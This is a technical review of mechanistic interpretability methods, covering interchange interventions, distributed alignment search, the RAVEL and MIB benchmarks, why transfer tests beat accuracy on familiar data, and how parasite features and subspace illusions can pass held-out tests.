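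Both terms are cross-entropies. For the country, the cause term rewards "Japan" when the prompt asks about the country, and the isolation term rewards "French" when it asks about the language.

The table shows results for Llama2-7B on cities and verbs that were not in the training set.

| Attribute | Method | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57 |
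| Country | Multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74 |
| Language | DAS | 74.0 | 36.3 | 55 |
| Language | Multi-task DAS | 51.7 | 86.4 | 69 |
| All six city attributes | DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62 |
| All six city attributes | Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73 |
| Past tense of a verb | DAS | 92.0 | 11.9 | 52 |
| Past tense of a verb | Multi-task DAS | 1.2 | 88.4 | 45 |

The ordinary DAS subspace for the country scored well on cause, but intervening on it also changed the answers about other attributes 70% of the time, so the subspace carried information about much more than the country. The multi-task version disturbed the other attributes far less, but it also changed the country less often.

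The isolation score is just as misleading by itself. The multi-task edit for the past tense seldom disturbed anything else, but it changed the past tense only 1.2% of the time. An edit that did nothing would have an isolation score equal to the model's ordinary accuracy, about 95%, and a cause score near zero, for an average of about 48. The earlier overall scores on new entities, 56.5 for ordinary DAS and 60.1 for multi-task DAS, are therefore only modestly better than doing nothing, and whole-state patching did worse.

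An isolation test depends on a correct hypothesis about which variables the model treats as separate. Many time zones have names such as "Asia/Tokyo", so an edit that changes a city's continent should also change the first part of its time zone. Country and language are harder to judge. If the model stores them as separate facts about Paris, changing the country to Japan should leave the language as French. If it infers the language from the country, the language should change too, and a low isolation score would reflect the model's own reasoning. Huang and colleagues could not fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, with any of the five supervised methods they tried, though they could separate language from continent. Methods with different training objectives failed on the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model.

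Isolation also depends on the layer. The isolation score of the multi-task subspace for country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. An edit in an early layer may therefore change several attributes because the model has not separated them yet, even if it does so in later layers.

The isolation score for multi-task DAS tests new cities but not held-out variables, because training penalized changes to every attribute that the benchmark later checks. A stricter test would omit one attribute, such as latitude, from the isolation term and then check whether the country edit changes that attribute. The benchmark already tests ordinary DAS this way on every attribute, which is one reason its isolation scores are so low.

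*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* had a similar requirement in its search for carry digits. Swapping the carry into one column of a sum should change one digit of the answer and no others. The two learned subspaces filled about half of the state, and neither transferred reliably to the held-out problems. A large subspace makes it easier to change an answer but harder to change only one part of it. Huang and colleagues likewise found that using more directions generally raised the cause score and lowered isolation.

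### Later benchmarks with the same test

*MIB* adopted the cities part of *RAVEL*, with country, continent and language as the variables. Half of its source prompts ask about a different attribute from the base prompt. Whole-state patching failed completely. Trained methods could generally locate and separate the three attributes, although less well in Llama-3.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a state as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder learns this dictionary without labels. Labels are used only to train a mask that selects which features to swap between cities. In the original benchmark, sparse autoencoders averaged 48.6 on new entities, about the same as not intervening. Of the seven designs compared in *SAEBench*, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns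 general and specific features at the same time, did best on this test. Autoencoders with more than 400 active features tended to score higher than those with the usual 20 to 200, perhaps because extreme sparsity forces several concepts into one feature.

Karvonen and colleagues also point out that changing a few features can be enough to change a model's answer even when the concept is spread over many others. A high cause score therefore shows that the edited features influence the answer, but not that they contain the whole variable. To check whether features contained the whole variable, Karvonen and colleagues set them to zero and measured whether the concept disappeared.

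Judging small differences on this test requires repeated training runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results for autoencoders trained with five seeds each. One autoencoder averaged 0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, with standard deviations of about 0.02. Its overall score varied by only 0.009, less than expected if the two parts varied independently. Runs with a higher cause score probably tended to have lower isolation, so if two methods are compared on one part alone, this trade-off could look like an improvement.

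Readers also need to check what each score means, because papers use the same names differently. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses "disentangle" for the score that measures whether the other attribute stays unchanged and "isolation" for the combined score, while Huang and colleagues use the two names the other way round.

### Competing variables with the same answers

Researchers sometimes want to know whether two learned subspaces carry different variables. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studied texts that refer to a technician as "they" and then a customer as "she", after which the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. The model could retrieve the pronoun already used for the technician ("they"), repeat the most recent one ("she") or rely on a stereotype about technicians ("he").

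The researchers trained a rotation for each of these mechanisms. They also built three datasets, each designed to isolate one mechanism by making the other two agree on the source's pronoun. They then froze the rotations and tested each one on all three datasets. The table shows IIA for the two models in which all three rotations came from the same layer.

| Model | Rotation trained for | Recency isolated | Binding isolated | Stereotype isolated |
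|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | binding | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Llama-8B | stereotype | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama-8B | recency | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-9B | binding | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-9B | stereotype | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-9B | recency | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

In Gemma, the recency rotation was almost perfect on the dataset that isolates recency and never succeeded on the one that isolates the stereotype. This failure to transfer is informative because all three datasets have "he", "she" and "they" as answers, so a subspace that merely carried the next pronoun would be unlikely to produce such a contrast.

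The evidence is weaker for Trinley and colleagues' conclusion that binding and stereotype behave like one overlapping subspace. In Llama, the two rotations scored within five or six points of each other on every dataset, but in Gemma they differed by up to 26 points. In Qwen-7B, they came from layers 14 and 7, so similar scores could not show that they were the same subspace. Shared answer words could also explain some of the similarity, since both rotations may partly encode the next pronoun. One could test this by asking the model a question whose answer isn't a pronoun, such as whether the text refers to the technician as "she". If swapping the binding subspace changed the model's "yes" to "no", the subspace would contain more than the next pronoun.

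### The same structure in different directions

A subspace can also fail to transfer because the model stores the same variable along different directions in the two tasks, as in the earlier French example. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) reports such a case. It isolates the parts of the internal state that depend on combinations of inputs and moves them from one domain to another, but direct transfer was inconsistent for combinations of three inputs.

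They then learned a mapping between the two domains' subspaces from 70% of the data, and transfer improved considerably on the remaining 30%. Direct transfer would be evidence that both domains keep the information in the same place, but this result supports only the weaker claim that they arrange it similarly. The mapping also has its own parameters, which were fitted to data from both domains. A control with the domains' values deliberately mismatched during training would show how much of the improvement the mapping could produce by itself.

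## Why transfer counts for more than accuracy on familiar data

The case for transfer tests rests on a comparison between two kinds of intervention. A faithful intervention replaces a part of the state that really holds the variable, in a form that the later layers use. A leaked intervention gives the predicted answers because of what its parameters absorbed during training. The argument has three premises:

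1. On familiar data, leaked interventions score almost as well as faithful ones.
2. Leaked interventions seldom transfer to unfamiliar data.
3. Faithful interventions usually transfer.

If all three are true, success on unfamiliar data is much better evidence that an intervention is faithful than success on familiar data.

### The argument in numbers

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of the result if the intervention is faithful, divided by its probability if the intervention has leaked. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that the intervention is faithful by this ratio gives the updated odds. The probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

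| Result | Probability if faithful | Probability if leaked | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score on familiar data | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Transfers | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Does not transfer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 |

Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% chance that an intervention is faithful. A high score on familiar data raises this to only 51%. If the intervention then transfers, the chance rises to 88%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 26%. The researcher can multiply the ratios because the transfer probabilities in the table are for interventions that have already scored well on familiar data.

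Even if tests on familiar data were independent, it would take 36 successes on them to shift the odds as much as one successful transfer. In practice they are not independent, because an intervention that passes one of them through leakage will usually pass the next.

The 0.90 applies to the harder cases, in which the alignment map computes the variable itself or makes a false link. It does not apply to an intervention that has only memorised its training pairs, because fresh pairs would reveal the memorisation.

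The other two premises affect the result in different ways. The next table varies how often each kind of intervention transfers.

| Leaked interventions transfer | Faithful interventions transfer | Ratio after a success | Ratio after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 7 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 70% | 70 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 70% | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 70% | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who wants to rely on a success mainly needs to know how often leaked interventions transfer. If they transfer 1% of the time instead of 10%, a success becomes ten times as strong as evidence of faithfulness, while a failure means about the same. Relying on a failure mainly requires knowing how often faithful interventions transfer. If they transfer 95% of the time instead of 70%, a failure becomes much stronger evidence of leakage, while a success becomes only slightly stronger evidence of faithfulness.

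In the last row, leaked interventions transfer as often as faithful ones, so the test can't distinguish them. The parasite features of Sutter and colleagues, covered in the next section, are one reason to worry that this could happen.

Several successful transfers are also weaker evidence than they would be if the tests were independent. Suppose that of 100 leaked interventions, 85 depend on familiar names and never work on new ones, while the other 15 compute the variable for any names and pass two tests out of three. Ten of the 100 pass the first test, as in the original table. All ten come from the group of 15, so each has a two-in-three chance of passing another test with new names. If faithful interventions that passed once pass again 90% of the time, the second success multiplies the odds that an intervention is faithful by only 1.35. Together, the two successes multiply those odds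 by about 9.5, rather than the 49 that independent tests would give. A second test adds more if it targets a different weakness, for example by changing the answer words after a test that changed the names.

The experiment with different names in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* comes closest to testing the second premise directly. The RevNet for the Pythia model with random weights failed on new names, as the premise predicts, but this is only one experiment. To replace the illustrative numbers with real ones, researchers would have to train many interventions on networks known to use a variable and on others known not to, and count how many transfer in each group.

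### Prediction and overfitting

Philosophers of science have long debated a more general version of this argument. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) calls the second case accommodation. An intervention's training score is a case of accommodation, because gradient descent adjusted the parameters to produce it.

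Whether a scientist saw the data before or after forming a theory doesn't change how well the theory fits them, but Hitchcock and Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the order matters because of overfitting. Someone who adjusts a theory to known data may fit accidental features of those data, and a successful prediction is evidence that this did not happen. On their view, fitting a theory to known data is a defect only when the method of fitting doesn't guard against overfitting.

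If a learned rotation has far more training pairs than free parameters, its training score should be nearly as informative as its score on fresh pairs of the same kind, so holding out more such pairs would add little. The rotation could still rely on something all the familiar inputs share, such as their format or answer words, and only testing it on a different kind of input can reveal this.

### Cheap implementation and good explanation

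Overfitting explains why a score may be misleading, but not why unfamiliar inputs matter. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a reason in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which examines what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain or a neural network, to implement an algorithm.

An early answer in philosophy was that a system implements an algorithm if its states can be mapped to the algorithm's states so that the two go through matching steps. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such a mapping is far too easy to find, which makes the condition trivial. Many philosophers, among them David Chalmers, responded by also requiring that the system's parts affect each other in the way the algorithm specifies, including in situations that never arise.

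Interchange interventions test this kind of requirement. But Theorem 1 of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows that if any invertible alignment map is allowed, a network that meets modest conditions implements every algorithm for its task. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat this as an even stronger triviality argument than earlier ones.

The hierarchical equality task illustrates the problem. Suppose a system computes L (whether x1 equals x2) and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never computes R (whether x3 equals x4). But the answer is true exactly when L and R agree, so checking whether L agrees with the answer gives R. With R defined this way, one can describe the system as having L and R and comparing them. To set L to true in this description, one has to fix L at true and also replace the rule for the final answer with one that checks only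 x3 and x4. This edit is complicated but has exactly the effect that setting L to true has in the algorithm.

One could respond by banning such mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard are instead inclined to accept that the system implements the algorithm, because the mapping gives full control over its behaviour in the algorithm's terms. They deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. If someone wanted to explain a single fixed artefact on a fully specified set of inputs, they see little more to ask for. But researchers are almost never in that position, for three reasons:

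- They observe only a small sample of what the system does, and want to know what it would do elsewhere.
- They may want to predict how the system will change with further training.
- The task itself is usually open-ended, and nobody has listed all of its instances.

A good explanation should predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. For example, suppose a child solves the equality task when the first pair consists of shapes and the second of smiling or frowning faces. One explanation is that the child judges whether the items in each pair match, then compares the two judgements. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, this explanation predicts success when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the original test did not measure the intended ability, and the internal state that seemed to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness within some narrower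 domain.

Geiger, Harding and Icard apply the same standard to distributed alignment search (DAS), and warn that a variable might exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. An algorithm helps with prediction only if the network converts new inputs into the same form, so that arrows, for example, set the same internal variable as faces did. They think this is unlikely if the mapping doesn't reflect how the network works. The algorithm is more likely to be a useful guide to new inputs if the network itself stores and uses the variable in the form that the mapping picks out.

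This is a reason to expect faithful interventions to transfer and leaked ones to fail, but it doesn't establish how often either happens. It is also hard to define "foreign to the way the network works" without mentioning generalisation. The authors think the same reasoning partly justifies the usual restriction to linear maps, but they expect some networks to need more complex ones. Transfer tests are useful here because they don't require deciding in advance which maps are natural.

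*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* makes a similar recommendation but draws a different lesson from the theorem. It concludes that causal abstraction, the framework behind interchange interventions, is uninformative about a network without assumptions about how networks encode information. On Geiger, Harding and Icard's view, the randomly weighted language model on which the RevNet scored perfectly could count as implementing the algorithm, but that would explain very little. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* instead takes such results to show that the notion of implementation has become too weak to be useful.

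Because the theorem does not guarantee that a learned map will work on new inputs, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests that generalisation should be crucial for distinguishing real understanding of a network from memorised training patterns. But its maps for untrained networks also worked on fresh data of the same kind, so a useful test has to include inputs that deliberately differ from the training data.

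### Predicting when a model will be right

If good explanations predict new behaviour, one can compare explanations by how well they predict it. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer unfamiliar questions correctly. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, described earlier, uses a frozen DAS subspace to carry a value from an unfamiliar question into familiar ones.

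They also tried value probing, which takes less compute because it requires no extra runs on other questions. It trains a classifier on familiar questions to read the variable's value, such as whether the price is above the lower bound, from the same subspace. On an unfamiliar question, the classifier assigns a probability to each possible value. If the highest probability is low, the method predicts that the model is wrong, because the state may lie between the usual values or outside their usual range.

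The researchers compared these methods with two common alternatives. Confidence scores use the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Correctness probes are linear classifiers trained to distinguish the internal states behind right answers from those behind wrong ones, so unlike counterfactual simulation, they need examples of wrong answers.

The comparison covered five tasks: indirect object identification, prices between two bounds, facts from *RAVEL*, multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and an instruction-following task. Each task had two unfamiliar versions, with changes such as spelling mistakes, rephrased templates or distracting text. These changes left the correct procedure the same but made the model less accurate. For example, rephrasing the templates for indirect object identification reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 71%.

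The table shows results for two tasks. The score is again the probability that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions in each column.

| Method | Familiar prices | New currency | Familiar names | Names from another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.804 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Correctness probe, last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
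| Correctness probe, location of the variable | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.804 | 0.611 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both correctness probes did better than counterfactual simulation on familiar prices. When the currency changed, the probes lost most of their advantage over guessing, while counterfactual simulation lost little. A researcher who chose a method by its score on familiar prices would have chosen a probe, which was the worse choice for the new currency.

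One of the probes used the variable's location, but its score still dropped from 0.955 to 0.693, so using the right location was not enough. The probe can use anything at that location that separates right answers from wrong ones on familiar questions. Counterfactual simulation instead tests whether the contents of the subspace have the right effect on the rest of the network.

Across all ten unfamiliar versions, counterfactual simulation improved on the earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. Value probing was less reliable. It came second on the new currency, but scored only 0.69 on facts about cities in another language, against 0.91 for the better confidence scores. Confidence scores also beat counterfactual simulation, by 0.93 to 0.86 when the researchers lengthened the instruction-following prompts and by 0.81 to 0.79 on the familiar exam questions. The researchers suggest that counterfactual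 simulation lost on those questions because the exam covers many subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the only shared mechanism they could specify was the multiple-choice format.

These results support the premise that faithful interventions usually transfer. The researchers chose variables that earlier work had located, and the frozen subspaces remained informative under most changes. But the experiments provide little evidence about how often leaked interventions transfer, because the comparison included none. Repeating it with subspaces trained on arbitrary answers would show whether those also predict correctness on unfamiliar inputs.

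Copying from an unfamiliar question worked less often when the model had answered that question wrongly, so some failures to transfer occur because the model did not carry out its usual procedure. Testing only on correctly answered questions removes many of these failures, which should make the remaining ones more informative. Suppose this raises the share of faithful interventions that transfer from 70% to 90%, while the share for leaked ones stays at 10%. The likelihood ratio of faithful to leaked would then fall from 1/3 to 1/9 after a failure and rise from 7 to 9 after a success.

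Subspaces with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, except when IIA was close to 100%. Some subspaces in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues think the model easily computes the variables in these subspaces whether or not its final answer is right. For example, it might read a price correctly and then compare it wrongly. Low predictive power alone is therefore not a sign of leakage. But if two subspaces have similar IIA, the researchers recommend the one that better predicts correctness.

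### The next input can always be an exception

Passing any number of tests doesn't guarantee passing the next one. The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* illustrates this with a small system that has two inputs, X1 and X2. An intermediate variable copies X1, and the output copies the intermediate variable, so X2 has no effect on the output.

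If the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), a false explanation in which the output comes from X2 passes every test, including tests that set the intermediate variable by hand. But on the input (1, 0), it predicts 0, while the system outputs 1.

The discussion below the post generalises this. Suppose an explanation is valid for some system on inputs 1 to n. One can always describe a second system that behaves identically on those inputs but differs from the explanation's prediction on input n + 1. The explanation passes the same n tests on both systems, so a researcher cannot use those tests to tell which system they are studying.

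The argument applies to transfer tests too. An intervention that works with new names, templates and currencies may still fail on the next change. As noted in the discussion, this isn't surprising, and researchers need assumptions that rule out such exceptions. One such assumption is that faithful interventions usually transfer. It relies on trained networks handling similar inputs in similar ways, which is a claim about how training works and does not follow from the definition of an intervention.

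The example also shows how to choose test inputs. More tests on (0, 0) and (1, 1) would not help, because both explanations predict the same results there, but one test on (1, 0) would show which is right. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends changing the inputs in ways that preserve the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. Preserving the mechanism makes a faithful intervention likely to pass, and breaking the shortcuts makes a leaked one unlikely to pass, so a pass gives a high likelihood ratio in favor of faithfulness.

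A commenter suggested instead adding a condition to the explanation, in this example that X1 equals X2. The post's author replied that this makes the predictions correct but not the explanation, because X1 causes the output even when the two inputs are equal. Here, the failure on (1, 0) reveals that the explanation was already wrong for equal inputs.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw a similar distinction for experiments on how language models refuse harmful requests. If editing an internal state changes how often the model refuses, this supports the claim that the edit has that effect under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new ways of tricking the model.

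### When a real variable fails to transfer

An attached condition is sometimes exactly right, because networks can use a real variable only on some inputs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found such a case in the way language models look up facts from a text. Suppose the base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source input is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The researchers copied the state at the last token from source to base, at a layer where the model has worked out what to look up but not yet retrieved it. The edited model's answer then depends on what that state contains:

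- If it contains a position, the answer is "jam", because the source asks about the second person and the second person in the base loves jam.
- If it contains the name from the question, the answer is "ale", which is what Ann loves in the base.
- If it contains a direct pointer to the source's answer, the answer is "pie", which also appears in the base.

Earlier studies had found strong evidence that models use position, but in texts with only two or three people. With 20 groups of items, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position controlled the answer only near the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position, which suggests that the model tracked position only roughly. The model also relied more on the name and the pointer in the middle of the list. A high-level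 model combining all three mechanisms matched the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

Leakage cannot explain the poor results in the middle, because whole-state patching has no learned parameters. Yet a subspace trained for the position on texts with three people would probably fail on most questions about texts with 20. It would be a mistake to take that failure as evidence of leakage, because the subspace could contain a real variable that the model uses reliably only in short lists and at the ends of long ones.

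Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for finding the inputs on which an explanation works. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable, with DAS or whole-state patching.
3. Test pairs of inputs in both directions, using each input once as the base and once as the source. Then search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs succeed both ways.
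4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

Testing the classifier on new inputs is important because one can often find a group of successes by chance in a finite set of results. If the classifier still works, the group probably reflects a real difference in how the model handles inputs.

When Li and colleagues applied this method to lists with ten groups of items, only 24% of pairs succeeded in both directions. The method put together questions about the first three groups and the last one, and left out questions about the middle six. On new inputs, a simple rule based on these positions selected questions with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier based on the model's internal features reached 98%. The explanation was therefore nearly perfect for inputs that researchers can identify in advance, which is much more useful to know than that it works about a quarter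 of the time.

A mediocre score can also mean that a location holds a different variable from the one tested. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where each of the three statements was true half the time. At one location, DAS gave an IIA of about 0.78 for the final answer. In the successful group, "A and B" was false for most inputs, so the answer was C. The location therefore seems to hold C rather than the final answer.

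A short calculation supports this. If the swap replaces only C, the edited network computes "(A and B) or C" with A and B from the base and C from the source. The predicted answer is the source's own. When the source's C is true, which happens half the time, both answers are true. When it is false, they agree only if "A and B" has the same value in base and source, which has probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.81, close to the observed 0.78.

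This case also shows that a transfer test can mislead if the new inputs cover too narrow a range. An intervention that moves C would transfer perfectly to any new inputs on which "A and B" is false, so a researcher might conclude that it moves the final answer. Including inputs on which "A and B" is true would expose the mistake.

The third experiment of Li and colleagues should be read more sceptically. They trained multi-task DAS on Llama-3.1-8B to change the language spoken in a city. The subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, but it reached about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so an edit with no effect would also score close to 100%. The high scores within each language are therefore not evidence of a narrow mechanism. In the list experiment, by contrast, the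 successful group contained questions about four different positions, so many of the swaps had to change the answer. Comparing each group's IIA with the unedited model's score would distinguish the two cases.

A researcher who sees an intervention fail on a new kind of input can narrow down the cause by running whole-state patching at the same location, using pairs for which the predicted answer is the source's own. If this works on familiar inputs but not on the new ones, the model no longer depends on that location in the same way, as happened with digit labels in the experiments of Muratore and Mathis. The variable may then be somewhere else, which is likely in longer prompts, where the relevant information can sit at other tokens. If whole-state patching still works on the new inputs but patching the learned subspace doesn't, the subspace misses something that matters there. Either it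 has leaked, or the model stores the variable in a different form on those inputs.

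## Interventions that transfer without revealing a mechanism

The case for transfer tests assumes that leaked interventions seldom work on unfamiliar data. This is plausible for an intervention that has memorised names, but less so for one that makes a false link between an input property and an output, because that link can work for every input with the property. Sutter and colleagues call such a learned direction a parasite feature, and found several that pass tests on held-out data.

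### A verb that follows the subject's gender

A language model that knows English continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". The subject's gender doesn't affect the verb, so the model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Sutter and colleagues nevertheless searched for a variable that makes the verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one.

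Two ordinary directions are enough to make such a variable appear to exist. A discriminative direction separates the inputs by a property, here gender, which the model needs in order to choose between "he" and "she". A steering direction changes the output once the state moves far enough along it, here from a singular verb to a plural one. A learned direction that lies between these two can connect them even though the model does not.

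Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman. The second determines the verb, which is singular below zero and plural above it. The base sentence about a man then has the state (−2, −1), and the source sentence about a woman has (2, −1). Patching along d = (1, 1)/√2 works as follows:

1. The difference between source and base is (4, 0).
2. The component of this difference along d is 4/√2, or about 2.83.
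3. Adding 2.83 times d moves the base state by (2, 2), to (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now positive, so the model continues with "are", as the absurd hypothesis predicts. Copying the whole state would have given (2, −1) and the verb "is". With the woman as the base and the man as the source, the patched state is (0, −3) and the verb stays singular, again as the hypothesis predicts.

The result does not depend on who the man and the woman are. If their first coordinates are −a and b, the patch raises the second coordinate by (a + b)/2, so the verb becomes plural whenever a + b is more than 2. An unseen uncle at −1.6 and an unseen aunt at 1.9 give a second coordinate of 0.75, which is enough to make the verb plural. Testing on new people would therefore confirm the false hypothesis.

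### When a false link exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that a false link of this kind exists whenever a layer has a discriminative direction, a steering direction and enough separation between the two groups of inputs. Their main theorem covers all invertible linear maps. Such a map can measure the difference between source and base along one direction r and move the state along another direction w:

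h_b + (r·(h_s − h_b))w

A rotation has to use the same direction for both.

In the example, let r be (1, 0) and w be (1, λ), where λ sets how strongly a difference in gender moves the verb coordinate. Suppose the gender coordinate has an absolute value between 1.5 and 2.5 for everyone, and the verb coordinate is always −1. Suppose also that the verb is reliably singular when the verb coordinate is below −0.2 and plural when it is above 0.2.

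- A man and a woman differ by at least 3 in the gender coordinate. To make the verb plural, 3λ must be more than 1.2, so λ must be more than 0.4.
- Two people of the same gender differ by at most 1. To keep the verb singular, λ must be less than 0.8.

Any λ between 0.4 and 0.8 therefore works on every pair in these ranges, seen or unseen. The general condition is

gap / spread > (m + t) / 2s

Here the gap is the smallest distance between a natural state and a steering threshold (0.8), and the spread is the largest difference within one group (1). The largest magnitude of a steering coordinate is m (1), the threshold is t (0.2), and the smallest magnitude of a discriminative coordinate is s (1.5). The example gives 0.8 > 0.4.

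Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. If the two directions are perpendicular, a rotation can move the verb coordinate by at most half the difference in gender, so the groups have to be further apart. They are far enough apart in the example, since half of 3 is more than 1.2.

The earlier theorem about arbitrary invertible maps relied on an unlimited lookup table and did not guarantee success on new inputs. These false links need only a matrix, and they work on any new input within the same ranges.

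### Results on new words

Sutter and colleagues used maps that are only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map applies a rotation, then mixes the first two coordinates with a 2 × 2 matrix, and the intervention swaps one of the results. For the verb task, they trained on 400 pairs in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and tested on 50 held-out pairs. The more flexible map had strong effects across the layers, while an ordinary rotation had weaker but noticeable effects.

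The gap between the two maps varied from model to model. In Qwen2-1.5B, intervening at the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17 with the flexible map and by about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both maps multiplied them by about 12. Ordinary DAS, which uses a rotation, may therefore find parasite features too.

Their sentiment task is a stricter test because the training and test words are entirely different. A typical prompt is "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is", which the model should complete based on the adjectives. The researchers trained an intervention to make the answer depend on the noun instead, with "positive" for entertainment and "negative" for food. The 600 training pairs used nouns such as "movie" and "dinner", and the 400 test pairs used others such as "concert" and "breakfast". When the two nouns came from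 different categories, the intervention multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37 on average.

This result contradicts the premise that leaked interventions seldom transfer, at least for new words in a familiar template. It does not show how often training finds parasite features when researchers test sensible hypotheses. These examples are harmless because nobody would believe that verbs agree with gender or that food is bad, but a parasite feature is more dangerous when it supports a hypothesis that sounds right.

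### The carry in addition

One such hypothesis is that a model stores the carry in two-digit addition as a variable. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry because 7 + 4 is more than 9, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the hypothesis is right, copying the variable from the second problem to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. *MIB* includes this variable, but rotations have had limited success with it. Arad and colleagues report that DAS reached 65% in its best layer for Llama-3.1 8B.

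Sutter and colleagues trained their more flexible map on 34,400 pairs in the same model, and it controlled the tens digit on held-out problems far better than a rotation did. They then gave three reasons to think it was a parasite feature.

Ablation means removing part of the state and checking whether the model still works. Llama answered 99.1% of ordinary addition problems correctly. Removing the two directions that the map used in layer 20 lowered its accuracy to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials.

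If the ones digits are random, 45% of problems involve a carry. A model that lost the carry and always assumed there was none would get only about 55% right, so the removed directions cannot be the only place where Llama stores this information. They may still contribute a little, because removing them lowered accuracy slightly more than removing random directions did. The paper also notes that language models can compensate for missing parts, so ablation cannot prove that the model doesn't use a subspace.

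The geometry supports the same conclusion. The researchers moved test prompts to many points in the plane of the two learned coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. They did the same for a genuine feature, subject-verb number agreement. Prompts with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and prompts with plural subjects lay in the plural region. Problems with and without a carry, however, both lay in a region where the answer did not change. These two groups differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other, so the natural difference between the groups did not point towards a change of answer.

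The third reason is that the method also worked for hypotheses that cannot be right, since no sensible algorithm adds, say, 3 because of a carry. The researchers trained it to use the carry to raise or lower the answer by n instead of 10, and it reached at least 96.6% for every n from 1 to 9. If the method can make the carry control any number, its success with 10 is weak evidence about the model. Like a control task, though, this test shows what the method can do, so the direction it found for 10 could still be genuine.

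Llama may still have a carry variable. It solves nearly all the problems, so it must handle carries somehow, and Sutter and colleagues note that it could store the variable in a non-linear form.

### The earlier dispute about subspace illusions

Makelov and colleagues described a closely related problem in 2023, with the same geometry as the earlier two-dimensional example of a false link. The inputs differ along a disconnected direction, which does not affect the output, but not along a dormant direction. A patch along the direction halfway between these two activates the dormant one.

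Makelov and colleagues found an example of such an intervention in indirect object identification, and Tanyel and Ayvaz compare the effect of patching the learned direction with that of patching the whole state. Patching the direction in an MLP, one component of a layer, reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Copying the MLP's whole output increased that preference by 8%. Makelov and colleagues concluded that such a direction is an illusion because the network does not normally use this route.

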